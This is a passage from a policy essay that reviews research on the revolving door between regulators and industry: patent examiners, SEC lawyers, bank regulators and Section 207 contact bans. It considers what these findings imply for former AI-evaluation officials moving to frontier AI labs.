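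The firms' later behaviour is more informative. Shive and Forster found that firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level in the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator. Firms also reduced their reliance on borrowed money, some partly by paying smaller dividends. Firms that employed former regulators were more likely to have a chief risk officer and a board committee devoted to risk.

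Shive and Forster found that financial firms took less risk after hiring former regulators. A firm that hired them to get lenient treatment would have had less reason to become safer. The drop in risk was generally larger when the recruit came from an agency that monitors how much risk banks take, such as the Federal Reserve, than from one that polices markets, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. There was no drop when the recruit came from an agency that didn't regulate the firm. This pattern fits what Shive and Forster call the schooling hypothesis, that firms hire former regulators to learn how to satisfy their current ones. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) had earlier explored a similar idea using the careers of banking regulators. Some officials may even regulate strictly to show future employers their skill.

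The recruit may not have caused the drop in risk, however. A bank that has decided to take fewer risks, perhaps because its regulator told it to, might hire a former supervisor as part of the same plan, which would still look like hiring for expertise. Shive and Forster found no drop in risk when a bank's chief executive gained regulatory experience by being elected a director of a regional Federal Reserve bank, which suggests that the bank's own decision to take fewer risks mattered. They also found little sign of lighter enforcement or smaller fines in the two years on either side of a hire, although they could see only the actions that regulators made public.

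### Asking employers what they want

Studies of actual hires share a weakness because employers can choose only from the people available. If most former officials who know an agency's rules also have friends there, a company that wants only that knowledge will usually hire someone who has the connections too.

Miller, McCrain and colleagues (2024), in *Partisanship, Expertise, or Connections?*, avoided this with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between invented candidates whose traits the researchers vary at random. One candidate might know health policy in depth but have no contacts on the relevant committee, while another has the contacts but has never worked on health. Because the traits are combined at random, the researchers can measure how much each one matters by itself.

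Miller and colleagues found that organisations hiring lobbyists wanted both expertise in the specific policy and connections to decision-makers. They found little evidence that employers valued connections more. Employers also preferred lobbyists who shared their ideology, but this preference weakened when the opposing party controlled both the presidency and Congress. A liberal group, for example, would care less about hiring a liberal lobbyist when Republicans controlled both.

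This seems to conflict with Bertrand and colleagues' finding that clients pay a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise. Both results can be true if connections are scarcer than expertise, as Bertrand and colleagues argue. If ten applicants understand an issue but only one knows the committee chair, an employer who values both qualities equally will have to pay extra only for the applicant who knows the chair.

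Survey answers have no consequences for the respondents, and some may prefer to think of themselves as people who hire for expertise. But reaching decision-makers is a large part of a lobbyist's job, so employers filling a post in compliance or policy research would presumably care less about contacts than these respondents did.

### Which officials become lobbyists

The jobs officials take after leaving government are another clue to what employers value. In *A foot out the door*, Bolton and McCrain (2023) examined 9,620 political appointees and career staff in policy roles who left the federal government between 2000 and 2015. Of these, 692 later registered as lobbyists.

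Officials in "professional" posts, which require specialised education and often involve scientific or technical work, had a 15.3% chance of becoming lobbyists, compared with 3.8% for otherwise similar officials in other posts. Better-paid officials were also more likely to become lobbyists. So were officials whose agency had more major regulations in progress when they left, but regulatory activity elsewhere in the same policy field had no clear effect. Employers seem to value knowledge of a particular agency's rules more than general knowledge of a field, although people who know an agency's rules also know its staff.

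Closeness to power also mattered. The predicted chance of becoming a lobbyist was 15.1% for political appointees in the senior executive service (the layer of managers just below the top), 10.0% for appointees confirmed by the Senate, and 3.0% for officials who were not political appointees. Career members of the senior executive service, who have some of the deepest experience of how government runs, were if anything less likely than others to become lobbyists. Bolton and McCrain suggest many of them may retire instead, since their average age was 52, compared with 39 for everyone else.

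Together, these patterns don't show that employers value expertise more than connections. Bolton and McCrain expect the two to reinforce each other, and a senior post usually provides both. Their data don't show what the officials who never registered as lobbyists did next, and companies may have hired many of them for their expertise.

They also warn that much of the research on lobbyists' revenue may exaggerate what government experience would be worth to a typical official. Officials decide whether to become lobbyists partly by guessing how much they would earn, so those who make the move may be only the ones with unusually good prospects.

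### What an AI lab lacks

Frontier labs rarely need to hire from government for technical knowledge, except on subjects where governments know things that companies don't. For instance, a lab that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon might learn a lot from a former government weapons scientist.

Labs are more likely to lack procedural knowledge, but they have much less federal regulation to understand than a bank or a pesticide maker does. In the figures that Emery and Faccio used, software publishers faced an average of only 276 regulatory phrases between 2000 and 2018, and data-processing and hosting companies faced 406. These counts predate most efforts to regulate frontier AI, but an industry with so few federal rules has had little reason to hire people who know them. If Congress passes binding rules for frontier models, labs will probably become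 much keener to hire the officials who write and enforce them.

For now, procedural knowledge is probably most valuable in procurement and in shaping policy that isn't yet settled. A company new to military sales has to learn how the Pentagon writes contracts, who can approve an exception and what happens when the two sides disagree. But knowing this might not have prevented Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was about how the military could use the company's technology.

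Procedural knowledge also goes out of date faster for some offices than for others. Someone who learned military procurement five years ago still knows much of what matters. But CAISI is a young office whose leadership has changed repeatedly, so a former employee's knowledge of how it works may be out of date.

Inside knowledge could be worth more to a lab than either of the other kinds. A lab would benefit from knowing which dangerous capabilities CAISI plans to test for next, what result would alarm its evaluators, or what a draft executive order contains. Much of this is hard to learn from public documents, because testing rests on voluntary agreements and officials are still working out the policy. But the knowledge goes out of date within months, and a former official has to call someone still in government to keep it current, which means the lab is then paying for access.

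## The case that jobs reward favours done in office

If jobs reward favours, the harm to the public happens while the official is still in government, whereas most of it comes after they leave if employers are paying for contacts or expertise. For example, an official lets a weak patent through or drops an investigation, and later receives a job as payment. Brezis and Weiss (1997) call such a job an "implicit bribe" if it pays more than the official could have earned otherwise.

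The hope of a job can also change how officials behave even when the employer isn't repaying a favour. Officials may spend their time making friends instead of pursuing cases if they think firms pay for contacts, or may work harder if they think firms pay for expertise.

### The same job offer can make an official lenient or strict

Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, used a mathematical model to argue that the revolving door can improve regulation. A regulator who hopes to work in an industry has a reason to learn how it operates, and that knowledge also helps them regulate it. The regulator may also enforce the rules more aggressively to show the industry how capable they are.

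Researchers often cite Salant's *Behind the Revolving Door* (1995) for the same prediction, but its argument is about investment. A utility that builds a power station has to trust regulators to let it charge enough to cover the cost. Salant modelled managers and regulators who deal with each other repeatedly, and found that the prospect of later jobs can improve a utility's performance if their terms in office are staggered. This suggests that favouring a firm isn't always bad for its customers, but the model doesn't predict that regulators looking for jobs will be strict.

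This example shows how a safety inspector's incentives depend on what the future employer rewards. Suppose the inspector could move to a private job worth $200,000 more than staying in government. A strict inspection takes extra work, which the inspector would pay $10,000 to avoid. The last two columns show what each choice is worth to the inspector on average, in thousands of dollars.

| What the employer rewards | Chance of the job if lenient | Chance of the job if strict | Value of being lenient | Value of being strict |
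|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency | 30% | 10% | 60 | 10 |
| Skill | 10% | 30% | 20 | 50 |
| Nothing, because the law forbids the job | 0% | 0% | 0 | −10 |

The first employer makes leniency worth $50,000 more than strictness, while the second makes strictness worth $30,000 more, although both offer the same job. If the law bars the inspector from taking the job, only conscience and the hope of promotion remain as reasons to do the extra work. A higher salary would strengthen the inspector's incentive, whether toward leniency or strictness.

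### Patent examiners and the law firms that hire them

Patent examiners are a good group to study for signs of favours. Each examiner makes many decisions alone, which supervisors mostly approve with little scrutiny. The US Patent and Trademark Office sorts applications by technology and assigns them more or less at random to specialist examiners, so examiners can't easily choose a favoured firm's strongest applications. Many examiners later join law firms that file applications for inventors. After two years, an examiner typically earns $75,000 to $104,000, while a new patent attorney can earn up to $160,000.

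Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired those examiners. The average grant rate was 63%, and examiners' grant rates were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for their future employers. The lower figure adjusts for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's overall success rate, so lenient examiners or firms with excellent applications can't explain it.

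An innocent explanation is still possible. An examiner who happened to see good applications from one firm might approve them and then want to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann checked this in several ways:

- Examiners were also more generous to firms that never hired them but were near the one that did. In the strictest comparison, firms in the same ZIP code received about 5 percentage points more patents.
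- The advantage for future employers averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. Admiration for a firm's work shouldn't depend on the job market.
- People often look for work near where they studied. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, while examiners who stayed did not. They had chosen their colleges before they saw any firm's applications.

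The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27% fewer citations from later patents, a common but rough measure of quality. They were probably broader too. Examination usually adds about 65 words of qualifications to a patent's shortest independent claim, which narrows what the owner can stop others from doing. Future employers had to add 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words, although errors in the claims data make this result less reliable.

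Apart from these favours, the examiners who left seem to have been good at their jobs. The patents they granted generally received 6 to 9% more citations than those their colleagues granted. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that Kempf found a similar combination among credit-rating analysts, who gave higher ratings to future employers but were more accurate overall.

This is strong evidence that some officials are lenient because they want a job, but much weaker evidence that employers reward them for it. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that leniency need not be the main factor in who gets hired, and a law firm might choose purely on expertise while examiners wrongly believe that a friendly record helps. In the earlier equation, R could then be zero and the public would still get bad patents.

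### Faster approvals just before a move

Katic and Kim (2024), in *Caught in the Revolving Door*, found that companies got faster approvals for genetically engineered crops from the US Department of Agriculture only in the period immediately before an official left to become one of their in-house lobbyists. If firms hire officials for contacts or expertise, they should benefit after the hire, but these companies gained nothing once the official had arrived.

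An earlier version of the study, *Antecedents and Consequences of the Revolving Door between U.S. Regulatory Agencies* (Katic, 2015), covers 4,603 applications to plant experimental crops. The department eventually approved about 96% of such applications, so companies mainly cared about the wait. It approved a company's applications around seven days sooner while the company's future employee was still in office. Other researchers had estimated that each day of delay could cost Monsanto, the largest applicant, up to $2 million, which would make the seven days worth up to $14 million.

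But in that version, only four officials had moved from the department to a crop company, and Monsanto had filed 78% of the applications. The effect also appeared only after a statistical adjustment for the kinds of company that tend to hire officials. Most of the officials with industry ties held senior posts outside the branch that regulates biotechnology, so they would have had to influence the applications indirectly.

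Research on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, gives a hint of the same timing. Commissioners who went on to industry jobs became nearly 11% more supportive of the industry in their last year in office, according to a review of that research by Dal Bó, cited in Charles-Cadogan's *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026). But in Emery and Faccio's study of government contracts, evidence of quid pro quos was "scant", according to ProMarket's *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025).

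### Prosecutors who were tough on their future clients

Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, often leave to defend the kinds of company they used to prosecute. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) asked in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* whether this made the lawyers more lenient. They collected 284 civil cases about misleading accounts from 1990 to 2007 and traced the careers of the 336 SEC lawyers who worked on them. About 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms.

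The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who later joined law firms won higher damages in their cases, but did no better or worse on the other two measures.

The pattern was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. For each additional case in the sample that the future employer had defended, damages were 28% higher. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. If these firms had been rewarding leniency, their recruits should have had the most lenient enforcement records.

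Able lawyers may win bigger penalties and get better jobs without working any harder to impress employers. deHaan and colleagues argue that ability can't be the whole explanation, because if it were, strong lawyers who left for other kinds of firm should have been tougher too. They also point out that the public benefits from tough enforcement whichever explanation is right.

A bigger problem is that an SEC lawyer can do a favour by never bringing a case. The SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated but didn't charge, so the researchers couldn't check for this. They looked instead at cases with heavy media coverage. Such cases would be hard to drop quietly, so they reasoned that any favours should appear as lighter penalties. They found no sign of this. Michael Smallberg of the watchdog POGO still objected. He told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between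 current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation.

The general pattern also had exceptions. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when their new firms had many former SEC staff. Connections are probably more valuable in both situations, so these lawyers may have had more reason to stay on good terms with people.

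### Bank regulators and heads of agencies

Lucca and colleagues studied when regulators get private jobs. They used the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for US bank regulatory agencies, and compared their job moves with the number of severe penalties each agency imposed in each state and year. If banks hire regulators as a reward for leniency, fewer should leave for banks when penalties are common.

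Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for banks when enforcement was stricter, the opposite of what we would expect if banks were rewarding leniency. The pattern held when they compared different states in the same year, so a national boom in banking jobs can't explain it. But the data don't show that banks hired the strict regulators. Banks facing a wave of penalties need people who understand the rules, and might choose the most lenient candidates available. The researchers call the test "admittedly naïve" and say it can't rule out favours in individual cases.

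In *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, Duchin and Wang (2024) studied 1,338 heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. In *Navigating the Revolving Door*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) define a revolving-door regulator as an agency head who worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after leading the agency. Agencies took 53% more enforcement actions a year under such regulators, and the total value of those actions was 486% higher. The comparison controls for lasting differences between agencies and for changes from year to year.

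The second figure looks too large to result mainly from one person's career plans. A few enormous settlements could skew it, and some of the cases probably began under a previous head. The comparison also combines people's past experience with their future jobs, so it can't show that the prospect of a job made anyone strict. Someone who already knows how companies hide violations might enforce the rules better without planning to return to industry.

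Strict regulation can also be self-serving. Revolving-door regulators were 45 to 60% more likely to oversee unusually complex rules, measured by their length and number of requirements and conditions. A regulator who helped write a complicated rule can later charge companies to explain it. Lucca and colleagues suggest a similar motive for bank regulators, so more regulation under ambitious officials isn't necessarily better.

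Other researchers have found that ambitious officials enforce less. According to Charles-Cadogan, Kalmenovitz and colleagues used federal payroll records to show that regulators who moved between government and industry started fewer enforcement actions and issued rules that cost companies less to follow. Duchin and Wang cite one study in which insurance commissioners who later joined the private sector were more lenient, and another in which SEC lawyers brought more cases after their post-employment restrictions became stricter.

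### Why the findings point in different directions

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same patent examiner treated different firms, while the SEC study mainly compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed. An official can be stricter than most colleagues and still be lenient towards one firm. In the patent data, examiners who left did better work than their colleagues except when dealing with possible employers. Averages for a whole agency could easily hide such favours.

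The number of potential employers probably matters too. Leniency toward a company mainly pleases that company, but tough, competent work can impress other potential employers. This fits Katic and Kim's result, which appeared when officials joined a company's own staff but not when they became outside lobbyists, who can work for many clients.

But officials with many possible employers aren't necessarily strict. Many law firms hire patent examiners, and examiners were lenient to several of them at once. All of those firms want the patent office to approve their applications. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC also wants mild penalties for its clients, but those clients pay it for skill in fighting serious cases, and a prosecutor who has just beaten the firm in court has shown that skill.

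Employers can also reward only the work they can see. Court records name the SEC lawyers on a case, so any law firm can look up what they achieved. A patent examiner's name appears on the cover page of letters to the firm that filed the application, so that firm knows whom to reward, while its competitors have little reason to look. Other regulators would not see a secret payment, but De Chiara and Schwarz (2021) argue that when a firm gives jobs to lenient regulators, everyone still in office can see that it keeps its promise to reward them.

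Finally, strict decisions impress employers only if they are hard to make well. Rejecting a patent application takes much less skill than winning large damages from a company with good lawyers, since examiners reject at least part of most applications at first. It can take years to find out whether a patent deserved approval, and by then the examiner has usually left.

### What this suggests about AI testing

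These conditions give some idea of what to expect at CAISI and UK AISI. Only a handful of labs build frontier models, and testing bodies often don't publish their results.

Suppose an evaluator discovers that a lab's model is dangerously good at hacking. Reporting this bluntly lowers the evaluator's chance of a job at that lab by 20 percentage points. It also raises the chance of a job at each rival lab by 8 points, but only if the rivals hear about it. Ignoring the possibility of several offers, the total change is

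change in the chance of a job = 8 × (number of rivals who hear) − 20

If the report is published, the evaluator gains 12 points with four rivals but loses 4 with two. If the report stays confidential, the evaluator loses all 20 points, however many labs are hiring. The example is also optimistic, because rival labs might worry that a blunt evaluator would cause trouble for them next. If all the labs dislike strict testing, they resemble the law firms that hire patent examiners.

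Evaluators are more likely to be strict when strictness demonstrates skill. Finding a dangerous capability that a lab's own staff missed is difficult, so an evaluator who does it immediately shows the lab that they are good. Labs need people who can do this, which gives an ambitious evaluator a strong reason to search thoroughly.

But an evaluator who searches thoroughly may still not report frankly. They could find a serious weakness, explain it privately to the developer, and then describe it mildly in the official report. The developer would see both the evaluator's talent and their tact. An SEC lawyer can't do this so easily, because the charges and damages that show a lawyer's skill also hurt the defendant. In AI testing, wanting a job with a developer could therefore make evaluators search more thoroughly for dangers while making officials and the public less likely to hear about them.

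The high pay at frontier labs would strengthen both incentives. Patent examiners seem to have bent their decisions for a much smaller raise, though they usually decided alone. If several evaluators have to agree on a report, one who is looking for a job will find it harder to soften it. A testing body could adapt Tabakovic and Wollmann's method to check for favours, comparing what the same evaluator wrote about different labs, especially in the months before leaving to join one of them. It would need to keep the evaluators' original findings as well as the final reports, since a mild report might mean only that the model was safe.

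## What differences in ethics rules reveal about the value of contact

The one-year contact ban in Section 207(c) can help to measure how much a lab would pay for a call to an evaluator's former colleagues. The ban begins at a particular salary, so some officials can avoid it by turning down a raise, and the size of that raise is a clue to what they think contact is worth. Comparing what an evaluator wrote about different labs might expose a favour, but it wouldn't show how much a lab would pay for contact.

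### What Section 207 forbids

Section 207 contains several overlapping bans. The Congressional Research Service describes a lifetime ban on "switching sides", which stops former officials from representing a private party on a matter with identified parties that they worked on in government. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) explain in *Closing the Revolving Door* that a broader two-year ban covers any such matter pending under the official's responsibility in their last year, even if they never worked on it.

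Suppose a CAISI official negotiates a testing agreement with a lab and then joins the lab. The official is permanently barred from representing the lab before the government over that agreement, and a superior who left at the same time would have to wait two years to do so. Neither ban covers a new executive order on AI, because a general policy has no identified parties.

Section 207(c) covers general policy, but it restricts only senior officials, for one year, in their dealings with their old department or agency. During that year they may not contact it on anyone else's behalf to seek official action on any matter, including one that began after they left. Kalmenovitz and colleagues give the example of a senior SEC lawyer who joins a law firm. The lawyer may not argue a case against the SEC, write to its staff about a proposed rule, or even sit in on a meeting with them. A wilful violation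 can carry up to five years in prison.

The same lawyer may privately advise the firm's clients from the first day, coach the colleagues who will attend the meeting, and talk to members of Congress about the SEC. In the earlier equation, the ban removes the part of A that depends on the old agency and does not affect K. Lawyers are a partial exception because they must also follow professional rules. According to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*, the rules in Washington, D.C. in effect require law firms to screen former government lawyers, which can limit private advice too.

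Whether an official counts as senior depends mainly on base pay, which excludes bonuses and the supplement for working in an expensive city. In 2021 the threshold was $172,400. Only about 2% of federal payroll records are above it. The highest base pay on the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, is at least $23,000 below it. An AI evaluator on that scale could leave government and contact former colleagues about a new policy within days.

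The ban also varies between agencies. The Office of Government Ethics can exempt jobs if the ban would cause undue hardship, and it exempted the SEC's staff for about a decade. It can also divide a department into separate components, which lets most of the senior officials who leave one component contact the others immediately. A senior official leaving CAISI would have to wait a year to lobby anyone in the Commerce Department, unless NIST counts as a separate component, in which case they could lobby the commerce secretary's staff immediately.

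### Officials who stay just below the threshold

If contact with a former agency were worth nothing, officials wouldn't care which side of the threshold they were on. Kalmenovitz and colleagues searched federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021 for signs that they did care. The researchers could follow about 2.9 million individuals over time. The abstract's figure of 22 million employees counts yearly records, and most people appear in several.

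They sorted each agency's salaries into bins $1,000 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the bins away from the threshold. The curve predicts how many people would earn each salary near the threshold if the ban didn't exist. Pay also piles up at the top of each pay grade, where people wait for promotion, so the prediction allows for that. If officials are avoiding the ban, there should be too many of them just below the threshold and too few just above it. The width of the gap above the threshold shows the largest raise that anyone turned down, and its depth shows how many people responded:

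share responding = 1 − (actual number in the gap ÷ predicted number in the gap)

If the curve predicts 200 people in the gap and only 100 are there, the share is 50%.

Economists call this pattern bunching. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found significant bunching in 33 of 166 agencies. On average, 49.8% of employees in those agencies responded, and the gap was $6,388 wide, or 7.4% of the average salary. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false threshold $20,000 lower, they found bunching in only two agencies.

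These figures apply to few employees and modest pay cuts. Writing for ProMarket, Kalmenovitz and colleagues say 49% of personnel accepted a $6,400 pay cut, but that estimate covers only people whose pay would otherwise have been just above the threshold. Only 4.3% of the employees they tracked in the 33 agencies were ever within $5,000 below it. The cut, $6,388 before rounding, is also a maximum, since someone who would have earned $1,000 over the threshold gives up only about $1,000. People near the threshold earn roughly twice the average salary, so even the maximum is about 3.5% of their pay.

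The people just below the threshold don't seem to be there because they were bad at their jobs. They had received nearly 30% more promotions and 22% larger bonuses than other employees within $50,000 of the threshold. As they got closer to the threshold, their promotions and raises slowed, but they were just as likely to receive a bonus, which doesn't count towards it.

They were also more likely to leave government, by 5 percentage points in the strictest comparison. Those who left were more than twice as likely as other leavers to register as lobbyists, but well under 1% of them did. Most of them must have wanted to keep open some other kind of job, such as representing clients at a law firm, or an option they never used.

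### Putting a price on a year of contact

A simple calculation turns the forgone pay into a rough price for contact. Imagine an official who gives up $6,400 a year for three years and has a 50% chance of leaving for a job in which contact matters. The ban costs nothing if the official stays, so the sacrifice is worthwhile only if avoiding the ban is worth at least

(6,400 × 3) ÷ 0.5 = $38,400

The three years and the 50% are invented for illustration. If that official expected to earn $300,000 in the first year after leaving, contact with the old agency would account for at least 13% of it. The rest could be payment for knowledge, contacts elsewhere in government, or a past favour.

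The result changes a lot with the assumptions. Employees who entered the $5,000 range below the threshold spent an average of 2.2 years there, and accounting for that would reduce the price to about $28,000. But only about 10% of employees close to the threshold left government in a given year. If officials decide each year whether to accept a raise, one who declines gives up $6,400 for a 10% chance of needing the contacts, which implies a price of $64,000.

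All of these are well below Bertrand and colleagues' estimate that being connected is worth more than $116,000 a year to a lobbyist. Both can be right, because their figure is what clients pay, some of which goes to the lobbying firm. It also covers connections to many politicians, while Section 207(c) bars contact with one agency.

Connections also lose value over time in *Working for the Revolving Door* (Bils and Judd, 2025), a theoretical model of lobbying careers, because former colleagues leave government too. The ban therefore probably covers the year in which an official's contacts are most useful, and multiplying $38,400 by the length of a career would overstate their value.

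### Other reasons to avoid the threshold

A second ban begins at exactly the same salary. Section 207(f) stops former senior officials from representing, aiding or advising foreign entities for a year. Because it covers advice, it removes knowledge value as well as access value for those clients:

value of avoiding the threshold = access to the old agency + all work for foreign clients

Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the value of contact from the value of working for foreign governments. An official who wanted to advise a foreign government on AI policy would have a reason to refuse the raise even with no friends at the old agency. The $38,400 in the example would then be too high an estimate of the value of contact.

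The researchers checked whether other laws might start to apply at the same salary by searching the US Code for 86.5, the percentage of a top appointee's pay that sets the threshold. They found only one other use of the number, in a rule about engine efficiency.

Pay scales are harder to rule out as an explanation for the bunching. One of the SEC's grades had a maximum salary just below the threshold for most of the period, so lawyers' salaries could have clustered there while they waited for promotion. The main analysis adjusts for this, but the results depend on the method of adjustment. When the researchers used a more flexible curve, the number of agencies with bunching fell from 33 to 28, and the average share responding fell to 27.8%. The Internal Revenue Service, which supplied nearly half of the records from the original 33 agencies, was no longer among them. The shares for single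 agencies are also very imprecise. The IRS's share is 32.9%, with a standard error of 48.5 percentage points.

The list of 33 also includes the National Gallery of Art and the US Holocaust Memorial Council, which don't regulate any industry. These two odd results could be due to chance, since the false threshold also picked out two agencies. Or people there may have avoided the threshold for reasons unrelated to selling access.

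Other problems make contact look less valuable than it is. Some officials can't control their pay precisely, and some may not know about the ban. Officials who are sure they will never leave government have no reason to avoid the ban, however good their contacts are.

### The SEC before and after its exemption

The SEC's history helps separate the effect of the ban from the effect of pay scales. The Office of Government Ethics exempted SEC staff from the ban in late 2003, when a new pay system was about to give large raises that could have put many of them over the threshold. In 2013 the SEC asked to end the exemption, and the ban took effect in April 2014.

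Kalmenovitz and colleagues found no clear bunching at the SEC while it was exempt and significant bunching afterwards. Among enforcement lawyers within $5,000 of the threshold, the share below it rose from 64% to 94%. The estimated gap was $22,000 wide, far more than the average, although estimates ranged from $14,000 to $36,000 across different versions of the analysis. This is the study's best evidence that officials care about the ban itself, because a fixed quirk of the SEC's pay scale would have produced the same cluster in both periods. However, the SEC had also changed how it set new employees' pay in 2012.

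The researchers then asked whether the ban changed how SEC lawyers did their jobs. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing lawyers just above the threshold, whom the ban now covered, with those just below it, before and after 2014. If lawyers had been lenient with companies in the hope of a job, those who could no longer offer a new employer immediate contact with the SEC should have become tougher.

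After 2014, lawyers above the threshold became 35 percentage points more likely, relative to those below it, to file at least one enforcement action in a year. That increase is slightly larger than the average chance for the whole sample. Lawyers above the threshold also became relatively more likely to lead cases, allege fraud and file contested cases, but there was no clear change in settled cases. Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that the prospect of a private job makes regulators lenient.

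The simplest version of their comparison, without any controls, suggests some caution. In that version, lawyers below the threshold became 40 points less likely to file a case after 2014, while the figure for those above it fell by only 2 points:

change above the threshold = −40 + 38 = −2

The lawyers who had become subject to the ban filed about as many cases as before, and the gap opened because lawyers below the threshold filed fewer. This is odd, because the ban didn't apply to lawyers below the threshold in either period. Perhaps enforcement was falling across the SEC and the ban offset the fall for the lawyers it covered. The researchers also note that the growing number of lawyers below the threshold may have had to share a limited supply of cases, and they control for this in their stricter comparisons.

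Sorting is another possible explanation. Before 2014, being above or below the threshold made no difference to a lawyer's future job. Afterwards, lawyers had a reason to stay below it if they planned to leave, but not if they wanted a career at the SEC. If the lawyers who planned to leave had always filed fewer cases, the gap would appear even if nobody changed how many cases they filed. Few lawyers remained above the threshold, too, and the published percentages imply that the result depends on only about 60 yearly records from that group.

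If the leniency result is right, it is evidence about access as well as favours. Under the ban, these lawyers could still take the same jobs and use the same expertise, so it could change their conduct only if immediate contact with the SEC was a large part of what they expected to sell.

The study's other evidence of leniency is weaker. The 33 agencies with bunching had 15% fewer regulations than the others, and companies spent less time complying with them. But this compares agencies with different jobs and controls for none of the differences. Kalmenovitz also worked on the research by Duchin and colleagues, which found that regulators who had moved in and out of the private sector enforced rules more strictly. That research followed senior regulators instead of whole agencies, so the two findings don't directly conflict, but together they make a general claim about leniency hard to defend.

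### Where contact seems to matter most

The 133 agencies without significant bunching include NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Energy. Many of their staff could get good private jobs, yet they don't seem to give up pay to keep the right to contact former colleagues. We would expect this if employers wanted them for their scientific or engineering expertise, which the ban doesn't stop them from selling. But it doesn't prove that employers do, since these officials may have little control over their pay or no plans to leave.

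Bunching was more common in agencies that could write rules, bring lawsuits and manage their budgets with little supervision from the rest of government. These included several financial regulators. The agencies with bunching also attracted more lobbying, about $9.6 million a year each compared with $6.6 million for the others. It makes sense that contact would be worth more when the official has the power to make decisions.

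Staff also responded when their agency became more powerful. After the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act overhauled financial regulation, 25 agencies began work on 451 new rules. Employees in those agencies became 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to have a salary just below the threshold, depending on how broadly the researchers defined "just below". There was no matching increase just above it.

Emery and Faccio found that companies hire more of an agency's former staff when its rules multiply, which looks like demand for expertise. If the Dodd-Frank result means that officials became keener to avoid a contact ban, they probably expected contact to become more valuable too, because a ban doesn't reduce the value of understanding new rules. But they may just have thought they were more likely to leave.

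CAISI doesn't fit neatly into either group. It employs technical specialists and can't write binding rules or bring lawsuits, which suggests that contact with it would be worth little. But the Commerce Department is on the list of 33, with a gap of $5,000. The list doesn't name NIST, but it does include the Technology Administration, the Commerce office NIST belonged to until 2007. Nearly all of these records predate the labs' interest in government testing.

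### What would happen if the ban changed

Kalmenovitz and colleagues used their estimates in a model of an official's career to predict the effects of different rules. In its simplest form, the largest share of pay that an official will give up to avoid the ban is

share of pay given up = λ × θ × τ ÷ (r − μ)

Here λ is the yearly chance of leaving, θ is how attractive private pay is relative to government pay, and τ is the share of later private earnings that the ban takes away. The interest rate r and the growth rate of pay μ convert future losses into today's money. For the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, the researchers' values give 0.134 × 1.1 × 0.028 ÷ 0.079, or about 5%, which is close to the $10,000 gap they found there.

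They then allowed officials to choose how lenient to be. In the model, leniency improves an official's private pay but might be discovered and punished. The average predictions for the agencies with bunching were:

| Change in policy | Change in leniency | Change in people willing to work in government |
|---|---|---|
| Ban lasts two years instead of one | −0.5% | −0.13% |
| No ban | +1.7% | +0.18% |
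| Leniency costs officials twice as much | −50.2% | −4.1% |

Changing the length of the ban makes little difference, partly because officials can avoid it by staying below the threshold. When the ban doubles in length, so does the pay they are willing to give up. The researchers suggest that closer monitoring would do more.

The 50% figure is close to being an assumption, however. If the benefit of leniency is b for each unit of leniency l, and its cost is ½γl², an official does best by choosing

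l = b ÷ γ

Doubling γ, which represents how costly leniency is, then halves l regardless of the data. The full model is slightly more complicated, but every agency result the researchers list for this policy is between 50.0% and 50.4%. These results don't show how much monitoring a government would need to double that cost.

The value of τ matters more for the question of connections and expertise. Kalmenovitz and colleagues assume that the ban costs former officials a full year of private earnings, even though they can work and give private advice during that year. In effect, the model treats a contact ban as an employment ban and sets the value of knowledge in that first year to zero. They also mention an alternative in which the ban costs half a year's earnings. The true fraction is A's share of the hire's value, which is unknown, so the model can't be used to determine how much of an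 official's pay is for contact.

Some of the model's other values are hard to believe. It implies that Commerce Department staff value a private job only a fifth as much as a government job, yet give up pay to protect it. This is because it uses a yearly departure rate of nearly 50% for the department, which can't be typical of senior officials there.

The estimates also changed a good deal between drafts. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) summarises the draft that Kalmenovitz presented in April 2023, six months before the one described here.

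| Estimate | April 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies with bunching | 13 | 33 |
| Share of employees responding | 32% | 49.8% |
| Pay given up | $4,000 (5%) | $6,388 (7.4%) |
| Fewer regulations in those agencies | 51% | 15% |
| Change in leniency if the ban doubled | −2% | −0.5% |
| Change in leniency with no ban | almost +3% | +1.7% |

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also became more careful about their claims. In their July draft they claimed "the first causal evidence" of revolving-door incentives, but by October they had changed this to "the first systematic evidence". Xiao (2025) lists the paper as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*, and the numbers may well change again in the published version. The finding that bunching exists has held in every revision, so it deserves more confidence than any particular dollar figure.

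### Congress and the states

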